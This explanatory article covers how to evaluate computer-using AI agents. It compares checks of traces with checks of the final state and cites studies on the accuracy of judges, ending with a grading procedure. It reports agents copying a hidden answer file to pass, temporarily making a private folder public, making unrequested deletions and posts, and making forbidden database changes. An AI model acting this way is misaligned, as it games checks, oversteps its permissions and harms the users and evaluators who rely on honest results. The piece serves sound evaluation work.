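Inspecting only the results can miss changes that an agent makes and then reverses. For example, an agent might make a private folder public so that it can copy a file, then restore the original setting. The folder's settings are the same before and after the run, although anyone with the link could have opened it in between. To detect the temporary change, an evaluator needs the trace or a log kept by the file-sharing service.

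Copied answers are also hard to detect from the result. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Scale AI, which produces training data for AI developers, describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. The agent found the file of expected answers and copied its text word for word, and the reports passed. The trace showed the agent opening the answer file, which nobody could have learned from the reports. Guesses are hard to detect for a similar reason, since a lucky guess can put the same number in a cell as a careful calculation.

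In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to measure how often an apparently successful run contains a fault of this kind. They used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 check each transcript against six criteria, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. Depending on the agent and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes failed at least one criterion. The extra criteria also changed the ranking of agents. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had an ordinary success rate of 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%, but when a run also had to meet all six criteria, their rates fell to 16% and 27%.

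The researchers then read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 95% of the flags, but this check doesn't show how many faults GPT-5 missed. The criteria also weight every violation equally, so misdescribing a rule counts as much as issuing an unauthorised refund. Many of these runs may have given customers what they wanted, and whether the runs should count as failures depends on how much the operator cares about the rule the agent broke.

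### Side effects

Unrequested changes often remain in the final state, so an artifact judge can find them if it has an earlier state to compare with. If a user asks for one new calendar entry, a script that searches only for that entry will pass a run in which the agent also deleted three others. Comparing the calendar with a copy from before the run would reveal the deletions.

The trace can contain the same evidence, but judges are poor at spotting it. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues asked experts whether each run included unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. A judge built on GPT-4o mini flagged between 32% and 76% of the runs with such actions, depending on its input, but only about 7% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, but newer judges can also miss side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the unrequested Slack post in AgentHorizon.

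### When a check of the final state is wrong

A check can have access to stored data and still test the wrong thing. AgentRewardBench covers 1,302 web runs by four models on five benchmarks. Experts labelled the runs and could open the environment when the screenshots were not enough. The benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% against these labels but a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected almost half of the successful runs.

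Some of these rules inspect the site's state, while others compare the agent's answer with a fixed text. In one task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the park's name on its own.

On the WebArena benchmark, the official rules made errors large enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%, but the rules gave them success rates of 25.6% and 29.5%.

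None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision. The best, a GPT-4o judge that read the actions and a text version of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. Judging by the ratio of recall to precision, the official rules reported about two-thirds of the true success rate on these runs, while the GPT-4o judge overstated it by about a fifth. These judges date from April 2025 and earlier, so their precision is weak evidence about current models. Any benchmark that compares answers too literally will undercount successes as the official rules did, regardless of a model's age.

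Checks can also be too lenient. Shi and colleagues at Scale found checks that searched for expected words or numbers anywhere in a file. An agent could get full marks by pasting in unstructured text, without building a table or labeling any of the numbers. Other checks gave credit for repeating the prompt's wording, and some gave more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited original.

The Scale team had used coding models to write 603 checks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. To test whether the checks could detect a bad answer, the team took 38 office tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document. None of the altered documents failed, and 25 still received full marks. The checks detected the error in the other 13, but the changed number was one of many items in a weighted average, so the scores fell by at most 10.7%.

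A model that opens the files can also be misled if it receives only part of their contents. When the team gave a judge the reference version of a financial memo, the judge scored it 0.5 out of 1. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted its text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct, while stating that it could not verify them. Once it received images of the charts, it gave the reference memo 0.98 and gave 0.35 to a memo in which one bar showed a loss as a gain.

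### Two evaluators that measure different things

In a November 2026 study, Im ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench and graded each one with two common kinds of evaluator. One compared the final database with the expected one, and the other had GPT-4.1 mini read the transcript. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time, mostly because it was lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the database comparison failed.

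Two people then labelled 120 conversations, deciding separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes, including the cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow.

Im also tested a very simple rule that considers only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The table compares the evaluators, with the models reading full transcripts.

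| Evaluator | Agreement on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes accepted, of 11 | Fully correct runs rejected, of 55 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison with the expected database | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

For forbidden changes, one fact about the final state was more useful than a strong model's reading of the whole conversation. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. However, the two-fact rule missed 25 conversations in which the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or acted at the wrong time.

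Neither approach judged policy compliance better than an evaluator that always answered "compliant", which would have agreed with the labels 68.8% of the time. The database comparison agreed 65.3% of the time and the GPT-4.1 mini judge 67.2%. The two annotators also found compliance hard to judge, agreeing on 65% of conversations at first and 74% after they had clarified the criteria.

As part of that clarification, the annotators decided to call a conversation compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes on the way. Their labels therefore leave out some of the faults that only a trace could reveal, which limits what the study can show about forbidden steps. One annotator was Im, and the other worked at the same organisation.

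More evidence does not help a judge that applies the rules badly. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades agents using traces, snapshots of the final environment and audit logs, which the services keep of every request they receive. Its fixed rules and model judge together found 27 safety violations in runs by five models. A model that read the full transcript, including every tool call, as well as the source code of the grading rules, missed 12 of the 27. When also given the audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

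The judge had the record of every action, so the paper's explanation for the missed violations, "trajectory-opaque" evaluation, does not fit. The judge lacked a reliable way to apply an exact rule, and a short program can do that by searching the log for a forbidden call. If an evaluator can express a prohibition precisely, it makes sense to check it with a program and use the model for questions such as whether an email is polite.

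### What gets in the way of inspection

Outside evaluators usually cannot query a live website's database, but they can sometimes check more than the trace by opening the order history in the agent's logged-in browser session. That page shows only what the company chooses to display, and the session may expire before the evaluators open it.

Inspecting the results can also change them. Opening an email may mark it as read, and opening a spreadsheet may recalculate a formula that depends on today's date. A judge that clicks through an application could save a file that the agent left unsaved. One safeguard is to compare the stored data before and after each check, as VeriCUA does. Inspecting a copy is simpler, but this doesn't work for outside services that can't be copied.

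Privacy is a harder problem on a real person's computer than in a sandbox. To confirm that an agent changed nothing outside its task, an evaluator may need access to the whole disk and mailbox, including other people's messages. If the judge is a commercial model, that material may also go to another company. Fingerprinting can reduce this exposure. A program computes a short code from each file's contents before and after the run, and the judge needs to open only the files whose codes changed. Traces also carry a privacy risk, because screenshots capture whatever is on the screen.

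Inspecting results costs more than reading text. Im paid $5.10 to have GPT-4.1 mini judge all 2,160 conversations with the policy document, about a quarter of a cent each. A judge that opens files usually uses more tokens and also needs a running machine. Someone also has to specify the right outcome. Im points out that recording whether a type of request should change the data takes much less work than writing out the whole expected database.

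### NorthCUA's evaluator

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), published in November by a Shanghai company that trains computer-using agents, describes an evaluator that examines both the trace and the live machine after the agent stops. It receives the task, the success criteria and a short summary of the run, and can retrieve any step, screenshot or saved file it needs. If the record is inconclusive, it can take new screenshots, run read-only commands, or look at the pages still open in the agent's browser.

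For a document export, the evaluator would begin with the recorded click, which shows that the agent tried to export something. Because the export may have failed, it would then check that the PDF exists. Finally, it would open the PDF and compare its contents with the source workbook, since the file could exist but have the wrong contents.

The evaluator keeps evidence from before the inspection separate from a log of its own actions, so that the agent gets no credit for something the evaluator did. It needs explicit permission for any check that could change the machine, and should preserve the original state, for example by running the check on a copy. If that is impossible, it relies on the existing record or leaves the question unresolved. If the inspection itself fails, the evaluator does not count that as a failure of the task. In the final report, it can call a run a success, a partial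 success, a failure or uncertain, and it rates the quality of the agent's work separately from the result.

The design deals with many of the problems above, but its description doesn't report how often the evaluator agrees with human labels. The performance of the trained agents does not fill that gap, because it reflects far more than the evaluator's judgement. The largest NorthCUA model completes 88.6% of OSWorld-Verified, as graded by the benchmark's own scorer. The developers used the evaluator to choose runs for the first, broad stage of training, which included more than 100,000 runs. For the second stage, which included about 3,000 long runs, they accepted only those that passed scripts written for the task. Such scripts also supplied the reward in reinforcement learning.

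### One task, requirement by requirement

Suppose a user tells an agent to update the totals in a workbook, export it as PDF, email it to one person and change nothing else. Before grading runs, the evaluator must decide what some of these words mean. The "it" in "email it" presumably refers to the PDF. "Nothing else" cannot cover changes that the computer makes on its own, such as updating its list of recent documents.

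| Requirement | What the trace would show | What the files and application state would show | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The totals are correct | The edits, and the values on the screen | Every formula and value, including hidden rows | The saved workbook, with the totals recalculated independently |
| The PDF matches the updated workbook | The export command, and whether it came after the last edit | The pages and figures in the PDF | The PDF, compared with the saved workbook |
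| One person received the PDF | The address in the message window and the click on "Send" | The recipients, including blind copies, and the attached file | The mail server's record of the message and its attachment |
| The agent sent no other messages | Any other message it wrote during the run | The Sent folder, unless the agent deleted something from it | The mail server's log, or a complete trace if there is no log |
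| Nothing else is different at the end | Detours and accidental clicks, if the screenshots caught them | Every difference from the starting copy | A comparison of the starting and final states |
| The agent made no temporary changes | Settings that it changed and then restored | Usually nothing | A complete trace, or the logs of the programs involved |

An agent could export the workbook as a PDF, notice a mistake, correct the workbook and then email the old PDF. A judge that checked each item separately might pass the run, because the workbook would be right, the PDF would open normally and the email would have gone to the right person. To catch the error, the judge has to compare the totals in the attached PDF with those in the final workbook. The trace gives it a good reason to do so, because it shows that the agent corrected the workbook after exporting the PDF.

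Suppose the agent emailed the PDF to the wrong colleague, deleted that message from the Sent folder and then sent the PDF to the right person. The folder would contain only the correct message, but the trace and the mail server's log would show both messages.

The trace would be much less useful if the agent had accidentally sorted one column of a second worksheet. A screenshot might show that sheet with nothing obviously wrong, but comparing the final workbook with the starting copy would show every cell that had changed.

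The Sent folder is good evidence that a message left the account, but it does not prove that the message arrived. If the mail server's log is unavailable, the evaluator can either require only that the message was sent or leave delivery undecided. It should make this choice in advance and apply it to every run.

### A procedure for using both

1. **Write the requirements from the instruction alone.** Do this before looking at any run, and name the evidence that would settle each requirement. Decide whether temporary changes count and which automatic changes to ignore.

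2. **Copy the starting state.** Include the files, the application settings and, where possible, the data in connected services. Keep the expected answers somewhere the agent cannot reach, as Ye and colleagues do by withholding all grading material until the run is over.

3. **Record the run from outside the agent.** Save every screenshot and action, along with the logs of any services involved. As under VeriCUA's rules, the agent's own account of its work should not settle a requirement.

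4. **Freeze the final state before anyone inspects it.** Allow a short, fixed time for downloads and outgoing mail to finish, then take a snapshot. Give each judge a fresh copy.

5. **Use programs for exact questions and a model for the rest.** Programs can compare the two states, recalculate totals and search logs for forbidden actions. The model should receive both the trace and the files, with charts and page layouts as images.

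6. **Test the checks on wrong answers.** Change an important number in a correct file and confirm that the run now fails, as the Scale team did. Also try a correct result that an agent reached by an unusual route, to find checks that are too strict.

7. **Mark each requirement as met, unmet or undecided.** A run fails if any essential requirement is unmet and passes only if all of them are met. Averaging would let a neat layout make up for a wrong total. Report the remaining runs separately as undecided.

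8. **Have people label a random sample with the files open.** They should also have the trace and the starting copy, and the sample should include runs from all three groups. The evaluator can then estimate the judge's error rates and correct the reported success rate. The labellers should decide before they see the judge's verdict, so that its reasoning cannot influence them.
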